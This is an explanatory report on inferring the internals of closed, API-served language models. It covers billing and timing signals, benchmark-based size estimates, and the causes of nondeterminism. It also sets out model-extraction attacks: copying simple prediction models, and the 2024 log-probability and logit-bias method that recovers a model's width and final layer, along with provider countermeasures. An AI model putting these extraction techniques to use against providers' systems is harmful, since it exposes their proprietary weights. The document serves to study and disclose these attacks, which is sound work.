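# What outsiders can infer about a deployed AI model's internals

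## What an outsider can see of a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that a company has put into service. Customers of a closed model send requests over the internet through an API, an interface for programs, and the company's computers send back answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their strongest models this way. They keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on machines they control, and publish little about how many weights there are or how a model turns a request into an answer.

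Most people who want to know about a deployed model's internals have only black-box access, which means that they can send inputs to the model and observe what the service returns, but must infer the rest. A researcher comparing two models may want to know whether the better one has a better design or is just bigger. A customer paying for hidden reasoning may want to check that the bill is right. Regulators have a harder problem, because they may have to decide whether to believe a company's claim that its model reasons in text that humans can check.

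### The path of a request

When a customer sends a question, the service first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Customers can count these themselves with public software. One customer did so after asking a model to say hello world, and posted the result on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Discrepancy in Token Counts*. The customer counted 7 tokens in the instructions and 4 in the reply. OpenAI's record of the same exchange listed 17 input tokens and 214 output tokens, including 192 reasoning tokens that the customer never saw.

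After tokenisation comes prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, with all its tokens passing through the network in parallel. Decode follows: the model produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs its own pass through the network. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, wrote the total delay as a simple sum:

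time = prefill(p) + (o − 1) × g + overhead

Here p is the number of prompt tokens, o is the number of output tokens, and g is the time per output token. The formula subtracts one from o because prefill, the processing of the prompt, produces the first output token. Overhead covers the network and any waiting. For OpenAI's davinci, a model of the GPT-3 generation, they estimated 0.045 seconds to process a 512-token prompt and 0.030 seconds for each output token. The model could process about a page of prompt in the time it took to write one or two tokens, so up to a point, a longer prompt adds much less delay than a longer answer.

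Reasoning models add a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. The model generates this text by the same decode process as the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a request usually produces anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Customers can't read them. OpenAI offers a summary on request, and Google also returns only summaries of what its Gemini models write. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, and that Anthropic's recent models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. Customers often do receive the full reasoning, but in encrypted form that they can't read, so that their software can send it back with the next message.

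Each answer comes with a usage record, which lists the input and output tokens and determines the bill. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, however much of it the customer sees. A forum reply titled *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives an example with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, which OpenAI bills as roughly 3,300 output tokens. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its most capable model at $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output costs about 13 cents, including just over one cent for the visible answer.

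### What the network is made of

Nearly all commercial language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token internally as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the hidden dimension, or width. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list by itself. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the parameter count is the total number of weights.

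In the traditional design, a layer of width d holds about 12d² weights, so a model with L layers has about 12Ld², not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The table below compares that rule with the real sizes of five older models, taken from Narayanan and colleagues, and of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) gives that model's dimensions.

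| Model | Hidden dimension | Depth | Size by the rule | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 J1-Large | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 6.7 billion |
| AI21 J1-Grande | 5,120 | 50 | 15.7 billion | 17 billion |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 8,192 | 64 | 51.5 billion | 52 billion |
| OpenAI davinci | 12,288 | 96 | 174 billion | 175 billion |
| AI21 J1-Jumbo | 13,824 | 76 | 174 billion | 178 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 8.7 billion | 284 billion |

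The rule works well for five rows but is off by a factor of more than thirty in the sixth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers have many feed-forward networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes some experts as shared and the rest as routed. In most layers, the model scores how well each routed expert suits the token. In the first several layers, a fixed rule picks the experts based only on the token's identity.

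The model uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights on any one token, so either number can be given as its size. The 13 billion determine how much arithmetic a token takes, which strongly affects speed. The 284 billion determine how much memory the model occupies and, probably, how much it can memorise. An outsider who estimates size by timing the answers may therefore report a very different number from one who tests the model on obscure facts, even if both work carefully.

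### The signals that come back

Text is the most obvious signal. The model mostly determines it, but the provider can add its own instructions to each request and chooses the final rounds of training that shape how the model writes. A summary of the model's reasoning is even less direct evidence about the model when another model writes it, as with Anthropic.

Log probabilities provide much more information per token. Before choosing a token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some providers' APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial services now return only the chosen token's log probability, whereas they used to include several alternatives. In *GPT 5.2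 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, customers found that some GPT-5 models returned log probabilities with reasoning switched off, but that requesting two or more alternatives crashed the request on several of them. Other GPT-5 models rejected requests for log probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

Several parties share control over timing. The research group Epoch AI divides time to first token, the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives, into these stages: uploading the request, the network, routing and queueing, a search for stored results from earlier prompts, prefill, generating the first token, and the trip back. The customer's settings also matter. OpenAI lets customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and offers a "pro" mode that does more work on the same request. With Anthropic's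 models, hiding the reasoning summary makes the answer text start sooner because the server doesn't have to send the summary first, even though the model does exactly the same work either way.

Token counts are reported by the provider. A customer can recount the visible text, as the one with the hello-world request did, but cannot independently count reasoning tokens. The reported counts also contain mistakes. A Google customer complained in *Batch Prediction* that the record for a Gemini model left out the reasoning count, although every response carried the encrypted marker of reasoning. Another customer, in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, found that the hosting company Groq reported zero reasoning tokens for responses that visibly contained reasoning. These look like bugs rather than deceit, but they show that a missing or zero count is weak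 evidence that a model did no reasoning.

Price is the easiest signal to observe but the least reliable guide to a model's internals, because the provider sets it for commercial reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering the same models at 30% off to customers willing to wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% off to those willing to wait up to eight. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that running several models on rented hardware would cost as little as a tenth of the prices charged, though their estimates left out the cost of training.

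### Logs and weights

Black-box access varies in how much the tester can see. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses the strictest form, in which the tester submits prompts and sees only text, with no probabilities and no information about the model's design or training. Ellis and colleagues also use one log probability per token and the response time.

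Someone with access to internal logs, unlike an outsider, can see which model handled a request, how long the request waited, and the actual chain of thought. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checking charges for work the customer can't see may require a trusted auditor with partial access to such records, for instance to encrypted usage records. The auditor would tell the customer the result without revealing the company's confidential information.

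Someone who holds a model's weights and the code that runs them can count the layers, run the model on their own machines, and record what happens inside it at every step. But they can't tell from the weights whether the company served this model or a cheaper one to a particular customer, or whether it counted the tokens honestly. They can check this in the company's logs, provided that the logs are genuine. A regulator who wants to know how a model reasons and what the company did would need both the weights and the logs.

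### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders without either have one main method, and most work on inferring size and design uses some version of it. They find a signal that tracks the property of interest in open models, where anyone can look the property up, and fit the relation between the two. Then they measure the same signal on a closed model and use the fit to estimate the property.

In symbols, the signal s depends on the property θ and on everything else, λ:

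s = f(θ, λ)

The outsider learns f from open models and solves for θ. This works if λ is about the same for the closed model as for the open ones, or if its effect is much smaller than that of θ. Nikolić estimates parameter count from how accurately a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. He calibrated the relation on 19 open models before applying it to 21 closed ones, and he is unusually explicit about the conditions it depends on. If the models had differed mainly in how long they trained, and hardly at all in size, the same procedure would have measured training time, he points out, and nothing in the arithmetic would have revealed the error.

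The trick can fail because different designs produce the same signal. In a classic transformer, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so attention work grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the delay curves upward as prompts get longer. Epoch AI describes several ways to flatten that curve: replacing three in four attention layers with linear ones that need less compute, letting each token attend to a selection of earlier tokens, or limiting it to a window of recent ones. An outsider who measures a flat curve can tell that the provider has probably reduced the compute used for attention, but not how. Depth is also hard to infer, since a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times, can be as slow as a much deeper model.

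Inferring a model's size from its speed can also fail because of the serving system, the hardware and software between the customer and the model. Narayanan and colleagues found that heavy load could double a request's running time. AI21's 17-billion-parameter model was often slower than its 178-billion-parameter one because its response times were so erratic. Averaging over many requests reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct for one company having a faster serving system than another. After the researchers filtered out the noise, davinci took 0.030 seconds per token and Anthropic's v4-s3 took 0.057, though davinci had more than three times as many parameters. Ranking the two by speed would therefore have put them in the wrong order of size.

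The provider may also change or misreport the signal. Switching off log probabilities or offering a discount for slow service is enough to break a method that relied on the earlier signal, even if the provider doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Deliberate distortion is harder to rule out. Nikolić assumes that the provider is not trying to disguise the model's size. That seems fair if the company doesn't know about the test, but it is a much worse assumption if the company knows a regulator will act on the result.

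### One slow answer

When a customer asks a question of ordinary length and waits twelve seconds for the first word of the answer, a larger model, a queue, or hidden reasoning could explain the delay. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, which slows both prefill and decode. Just 400 hidden reasoning tokens would take twelve seconds at davinci's old rate of 0.030 seconds per token.

The customer can try to separate these. Asking again at a quiet hour should shorten any queue without affecting the other two causes. Switching reasoning off should remove the hidden tokens, and Epoch AI did this when it compared response times across GPT-5.6 and Claude models. But that option is disappearing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reject requests to turn reasoning off, so the customer has to ask something so simple that the model skips the reasoning unprompted, and then rely on the provider's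 usage record to check that it did.

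## First inferences about closed models, 2016 to 2023

### Copying small models

Before companies sold access to large language models, several of them sold simpler prediction services. A customer uploaded a table of data, such as past loan applications and how they turned out, and the service trained a model on it. On some services, the customer could then charge other people to query the model. Amazon and Google did not let anyone download the model, but *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider could often copy it just by querying it.

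The services made this easy by returning a precise confidence value with each prediction. One popular type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each of the d numbers in the input x by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the result into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees the probability can undo the last step, which leaves a linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant. The equation has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for them. On the data sets the researchers tried, this took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They estimated that the same attack on Google's service would cost less than ten cents.

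Decision trees, another popular type, pass each input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, so there is no equation to solve. But the confidence values differed enough between endpoints to identify them, and the researchers used these values to map the tree. Copying two trees on BigML, a smaller service, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. In these tests, the researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. They found that copying would still work if services stopped returning confidence values, but could take up to 100 times as many queries.

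None of this came close to working on a large language model, partly because of the model's size. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights almost perfectly, using 11,125 queries, or five per weight. At that rate, copying OpenAI's davinci, which has 175 billion weights, would take 875 billion queries. If each answer took a tenth of a second, as on Amazon's service, sending the queries one after another would take about 2,800 years.

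Researchers later developed more exact methods for neural networks, but these did not scale either. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons besides size. Some methods change an input number very slightly and measure how the output changes, but a language model takes tokens as input, and a token can't be changed slightly. Most methods also rely on the network using a particular simple function, while language models often use a different one, and they can't handle attention. The APIs also return numbers with limited precision. So most outsiders gave up on copying the whole model and tried to infer one property at a time, starting with size.

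### Matching scores to sizes

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave benchmark scores for eight models, from about 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The company then sold access to four models called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, without saying how large they were. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, estimated their sizes in *On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models*. Gao ran the four models on benchmarks from the GPT-3 paper and looked for the closest match among the published scores.

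The table shows two of the measures. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and perplexity is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability. In HellaSwag, it has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| API model | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy | Closest GPT-3 model | Its LAMBADA perplexity | Its HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
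| ada | 9.95 | 43.4% | 350 million | 9.09 | 43.6% |
| babbage | 5.58 | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 5.44 | 54.7% |
| curie | 4.00 | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 4.00 | 67.4% |
| davinci | 2.97 | 78.1% | 175 billion | 3.00 | 78.9% |

A single measure could have misled Gao. Curie's accuracy on LAMBADA was slightly closer to that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model than to that of the 6.7-billion-parameter one. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, babbage's 75.5% fell between the 1.3-billion model's 75.1% and the 2.7-billion model's 75.6%. The matches are convincing because most of the other measures agree. Gao warned that his versions of the tests differed a little from OpenAI's, and that OpenAI was probably still adjusting the models. He called the result "pretty suggestive" but not ironclad.

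The size estimate held up well for ada and babbage. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues measured their widths as 1,024 and 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed both numbers. The GPT-3 paper gives those widths for its 350-million and 1.3-billion models, and different widths for the neighboring sizes. Both models have 24 layers in the paper, so the 12Ld² rule gives about 300 million and 1.2 billion weights, before adding the token tables. The estimate has less support for curie and davinci, which Carlini and colleagues didn't measure, although Narayanan and colleagues also put davinci at 175 billion.

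Gao's method worked because OpenAI had published scores for a family of models that differed in little but size, and the API models apparently came from the same family. OpenAI published no such series for GPT-4, its strongest model in 2023, and developers kept finding ways to get better scores out of smaller models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI inferred that figure from price and speed, and says it could easily be off by a factor of two. Even then, GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4, and it generally scored at least as well, so anyone who ranked the two by score would probably have got their sizes the wrong way round.

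### GPT-4's changing answers

Most APIs have let customers set a temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the service always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but GPT-4's answers often varied. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* ("Have you ever thought about what makes GPT-4's output so random?") that a user had asked about the same problem with OpenAI's programming model Codex in 2021. When someone asked OpenAI's technical staff about it at a meeting with developers, they said they were confused too. They suspected a bug or some unpredictability in the optimised arithmetic.

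On August 4, 2023, the developer Sherman Chann offered a different answer in a blog post. Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023) summarizes the post under its original title. MoE stands for mixture of experts, the design that DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses. Chann proposed that the variation came from running such a model on many requests at once. His evidence was that GPT-4's answers varied substantially more than those of other OpenAI models, with some GPT-3.5 models as possible exceptions. He speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, might also be a mixture of experts.

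The mechanism Chann had in mind is real, and he took the idea from a Google DeepMind paper, *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*. To save money, a service processes requests from different customers together in a batch. If each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, any token over the limit goes to another expert or skips the step, which can change the answer. The same prompt could then get different answers depending on which other customers' requests were in the batch.

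Chann also had a separate reason to think that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. OpenAI had published nothing about its architecture, but a few weeks earlier Patel and Wong (2023) had described it as one in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. So Chann was mainly using a reported design to explain GPT-4's varying answers, whereas he was inferring GPT-3.5-turbo's design from the answers themselves. Many readers came to treat the varying answers as evidence about GPT-4's design too.

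Developers already knew of a rival explanation, in which small errors arise because the hardware adds numbers in different orders. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set* listed it alongside the mixture-of-experts theory and thought both were plausible. Outsiders could not have settled the question from GPT-4's answers.

### What Thinking Machines found

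In September 2025 Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an explanation that developers could test, because it came with an experiment on an open model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts from the fact that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round, and the order of addition can affect the result. For example:

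(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when adding it to a much larger number. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so adding them in a different order can slightly change its logits. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the new token.

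*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records such a case. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know", and the two answers diverged from there.

Thinking Machines Lab rejected a common explanation for why the order of calculations in a language model changes from one request to the next. The explanation was that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel, and the order depends on which finishes first. But when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

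The batch size changes with how busy the service is, and this changes the order in which numbers are added. When a batch has many requests, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole list by itself. When it has only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each list between several cores and combines their partial sums. The server would produce the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls what the others send.

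To test this, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers 1,000 tokens long. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team replaced the routines that do the additions with versions that keep the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

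Fixing the order made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fixed-order routines, though the team had done little to speed these up. A provider with millions of customers might well prefer to let the answers vary.

### Why the symptom can't identify the design

The Qwen model in this experiment is itself a mixture of experts, which uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights on each token. When the team left the experts in place and changed only the arithmetic, the variation disappeared, so a mixture of experts doesn't have to vary at temperature zero. Chann may still have been right about GPT-4, because OpenAI may have served it in 2023 with software that made tokens compete for experts, but the arithmetic alone could also explain the variation.

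The outputs of dense models, which have no experts, also vary. Yuan and colleagues ran four dense models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero under 12 combinations of batch size, chip type and number of chips, and all four gave different answers under different combinations. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. More precise arithmetic nearly eliminated the differences in accuracy on that test.

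Bayes' rule shows how little an outsider learns from the symptom. Write V for varying answers, M for a mixture of experts and D for a dense model:

odds of M after seeing V = odds of M before × P(V | M) / P(V | D)

Even if Patel and Wong were right that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, its varying answers at temperature zero added almost no support to their report. Such variation seems to be very common among hosted models. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) tested five of them with settings meant to remove all chance, and none gave consistent outputs over 10 runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of hosted mixtures of experts vary at temperature zero and 95% of hosted dense models do. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts should then raise that to only 51% after seeing its answers vary.

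Chann's better evidence was that GPT-4 varied more than older models. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to think that experts increase the variation. It found that tiny rounding differences during training can flip the choice between two nearly tied experts, and that a dense model is much more stable. The study concerns training rather than serving, but a flipped choice of expert could plausibly change an answer too.

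Direct comparisons of served models are less clear. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through open models in five different batches and counted the distinct answers. In the first trial, a dense model gave two and a mixture of experts gave four, which seems to support Chann. When Verma repeated the trial five times, the dense model gave one and the mixture gave two. A larger dense model also gave two, and a mixture of experts from OpenAI averaged 3.8. The mixtures varied at least as much as the dense models, but the ranges overlap, and the models differed in size and many other ways.

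Large variation in a model's answers therefore has many possible causes. Longer answers have more places to diverge, and a busier service will have batches of more varied sizes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds differences between chip models and updates to the software that runs on them. In 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could hold these fixed while comparing GPT-4 with an older model. A provider can also eliminate the variation. If OpenAI had served GPT-4 with fixed-order arithmetic and no competition for experts, its answers would have stopped varying, and anyone judging the architecture by that variation would have taken it for a dense model.

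## Output probabilities reveal a model's width, 2024

Several designs could have produced GPT-4's varying answers, so outsiders could infer little from them about which one OpenAI used. Log probabilities turned out to be much more informative, at least about a model's width. In March 2024 two teams independently published a way to use them to measure the width of a closed model. Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, presented it as an attack that providers should block. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used almost the same mathematics but hoped that providers would not block it.

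### Five scores from two numbers

When a transformer is about to choose a token, its last layer has produced a list of d numbers, h, where d is the width. The model multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

W has one row for each token and only d columns. OpenAI's models had vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens in 2024, while a typical width was a few thousand. The model computes about 100,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

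A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words shows the effect. Its two hidden numbers are a and b. The second column below gives how W computes each logit, and the other columns give the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Rule | a = 3, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 4, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | a | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fish | a + b | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bird | 2a − b | 5 | 0 | 5 |
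| cow | 3b − a | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of those two columns, because the prompt affects the scores only through a and b. Each list of five scores is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet. An outsider who sees only the scores can count the sheet's dimensions and learn that the width is 2, without knowing a, b or W.

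The same reasoning applies to a real model, whose lists of 100,000 scores lie on a flat surface with at most d dimensions. The surface could have fewer than d dimensions if some columns of W were redundant, or if the hidden lists spanned fewer than d dimensions. Carlini and colleagues considered both very unlikely.

APIs return log probabilities instead of logits, but this hardly matters because a log probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token. For the first prompt in the table, that number is about 5.42, so "cat" has a log probability of −2.42 and "dog" has −4.42, and the gap between them is still 2. Subtracting each list's average removes the unknown number and preserves the two dimensions.

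Rounding causes more trouble, because a real service calculates with limited precision. This moves the points slightly off the surface, so they vary in every direction, but much less off the surface than along it. When researchers rank the directions by how much the outputs vary along each, the variation drops sharply after direction number d. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and got within one of the true width on five, including a width of 8,192 for a model with 65 billion parameters.

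The exception was GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, whose width the method estimated at 757 instead of 768. The researchers inspected the model and found that at ordinary precision its hidden lists varied in only 757 directions. The other 11 appeared when they ran it at higher precision, but the variation along them was very small. So the method had correctly counted the dimensions the model was using, which the official width overstated.

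### What the two teams found

OpenAI allowed Carlini and colleagues to test five of its models. The table shows the widths they could publish, the cost of finding each width, and the cost of recovering W, the model's entire last layer.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
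| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team published the first three, which could do no harm because OpenAI was retiring those models. They kept the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths secret at OpenAI's request, and they deleted the data from the attack.

The team recovered W only for ada and babbage, and chose not to recover it for the other three models in order to protect their weights. Even the two recovered copies match the real W only up to a certain kind of transformation. A second toy model with hidden numbers twice as large and weights in W half as large would return the same scores as the first, so an outsider could not tell the two apart. The team proved that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable in a transformer, however many answers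 an outsider collects.

Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of output probabilities from a slightly newer version of the model and found an apparent width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096. They argued that designers traditionally choose powers of two, and that corrupted outputs can only increase the apparent width, since each points in a direction of its own. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model of width 4,096 would seem to have a width of 4,600.

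The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that OpenAI chooses widths that are powers of two, which it doesn't always do. Neither babbage-002's 1,536 nor davinci's 12,288 is a power of two. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the range the team measured without assuming hundreds of corrupted outputs. The measurement supports only an upper limit, and the same researchers later listed it as one, giving a maximum width of 4,650 in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). OpenAI did confirm the other team's figure, but that figure was for different versions of the model, and nobody published it.

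### What the width leaves unknown

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters on each token, based on a width of 4,096. Most known transformers of that width have about 7 billion parameters, and models that are unusually wide or narrow for their size often perform worse. They added that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

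That caveat has become more important. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, also has a width of 4,096, but it has 284 billion parameters in total. Even for a traditional model, the 12Ld² rule requires the number of layers, L, which can't be inferred from the width. A width of 4,096 implies about 200 million weights per layer.

In the equation z = Wh, the hidden list h could come from any neural network, as Finlayson and colleagues noted in passing. The method therefore works on nearly every language model but reveals little about any of them. A model with 30 layers, a model with 100 and a looped transformer that reuses the same few layers would all give the same count if they had the same width.

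The count doesn't reveal what data a company trained the model on, or how it taught the model to reason. A reasoning model normally uses the same W for its hidden chain of thought and its answer, so its outputs fill the same number of dimensions whether it writes ten thousand reasoning tokens or none.

Carlini and colleagues also inferred how ada and babbage rescale the hidden list just before multiplying it by W. Transformers have two common ways to do this. One first subtracts the list's average, which leaves the outputs with one fewer dimension if the researcher also removes any constant offset. The team saw this reduction in both models. They couldn't check gpt-3.5-turbo because they had deleted its data before they thought of the test.

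Recovering the earlier layers would require a different method. This one depends on the fact that, in the last step, a mixture of hidden lists gives the same mixture of scores. The earlier layers contain steps that don't preserve mixtures in this way, and the researchers saw no obvious way around them. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W would hold about 410 million weights, or roughly 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest would remain out of reach.

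### How the providers closed the leak

The leak depended on two API settings. One returned log probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens, and an outsider needed thousands per answer to count the dimensions. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the logits of particular tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a certain word. The bias also changed the log probabilities returned, so outsiders could combine the two settings to work out the missing ones.

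Carlini and colleagues had noticed the underlying mathematics in 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that they could apply it to commercial services. They warned the affected companies that December and gave them 90 days to fix the problem. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

OpenAI's customers discovered the change when their programs broke. One reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still affected which tokens the model chose, but no longer affected the log probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer observed that the API now listed the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. OpenAI had apparently decided it could show more of the probabilities once customers could no longer manipulate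 them.

This made the attack more expensive but not impossible. In principle, an outsider can reconstruct the probabilities from the model's choice of tokens alone, as long as logit bias still affects that choice. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the surface this way would cost about $16,400, compared with as little as $410 using log probabilities. They thought removing logit bias altogether would stop the attack, since they knew of no method that worked without it, but customers would lose a useful tool.

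Carlini and colleagues also suggested a defence that outsiders would not notice. A provider can add extra columns to W and feed them random noise, faint enough to leave the model's answers almost unchanged. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. A provider could therefore hide a model's width by causing outsiders to measure the wrong value, which is a serious problem for anyone using the measurement on an uncooperative company.

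Since then, log probabilities have become harder to get. In 2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, listed log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported with OpenAI's reasoning models. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this had been true since o1-preview, the first of those models. The reseller CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra 一覽* ("GPT-6 Astra at a glance") reports that OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6 Astra to remove the setting that requests alternative tokens.

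In July 2025 Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a post on the company's developer blog, Dong (2025) announced that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." This was an exaggeration, since the feature shows only the probability the model assigned to each token. Customers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had suddenly stopped working on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another customer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that models in the 3 series no longer returned log probabilities.

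The March 2024 changes were clearly a response to the leak, but the later ones may have had little to do with it. Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini more than a year after learning that they could expose a model's width, so that risk is unlikely to have been its main reason for withdrawing them. Competitors can also use detailed probabilities to train a cheaper model to imitate a better one, which seems a more likely reason.

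### Trade secret or means of audit

OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold two of the five numbers, so it evidently thought the width of a current model was worth protecting. But it is difficult to say what a competitor would gain from knowing it. Carlini and colleagues called their method stealing, but conceded that learning the last layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. They were more concerned about the precedent. Until then most people, including the researchers, had assumed that nobody could extract exact information from a large commercial model, and a later attack might extract more.

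Finlayson and colleagues agreed on the facts but had a different view of what providers should do. They thought that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, but that customers could use the same mathematics to check whether a provider had changed the model they were paying for without telling them.

The toy model shows how. Suppose its provider retrains it, and the rule for "cow" changes from 3b − a to 2b − a. For the first prompt, the score for "cow" is now −1 instead of 0. That list of scores doesn't lie on the old sheet, where the score for "cow" always equals three times the one for "dog" minus the one for "cat". If the provider had only changed the hidden instructions that it adds to each request, a and b would have been different but the rules would not, and the new scores would still lie on the old sheet. The researchers drew up a guide along these lines:

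| What changes for the same prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| The scores, but not the surface they lie on | New hidden instructions, or retraining that left W alone |
| The surface, but only in a few directions | Light retraining with LoRA, a popular cheap method |
| The whole surface | Full retraining |

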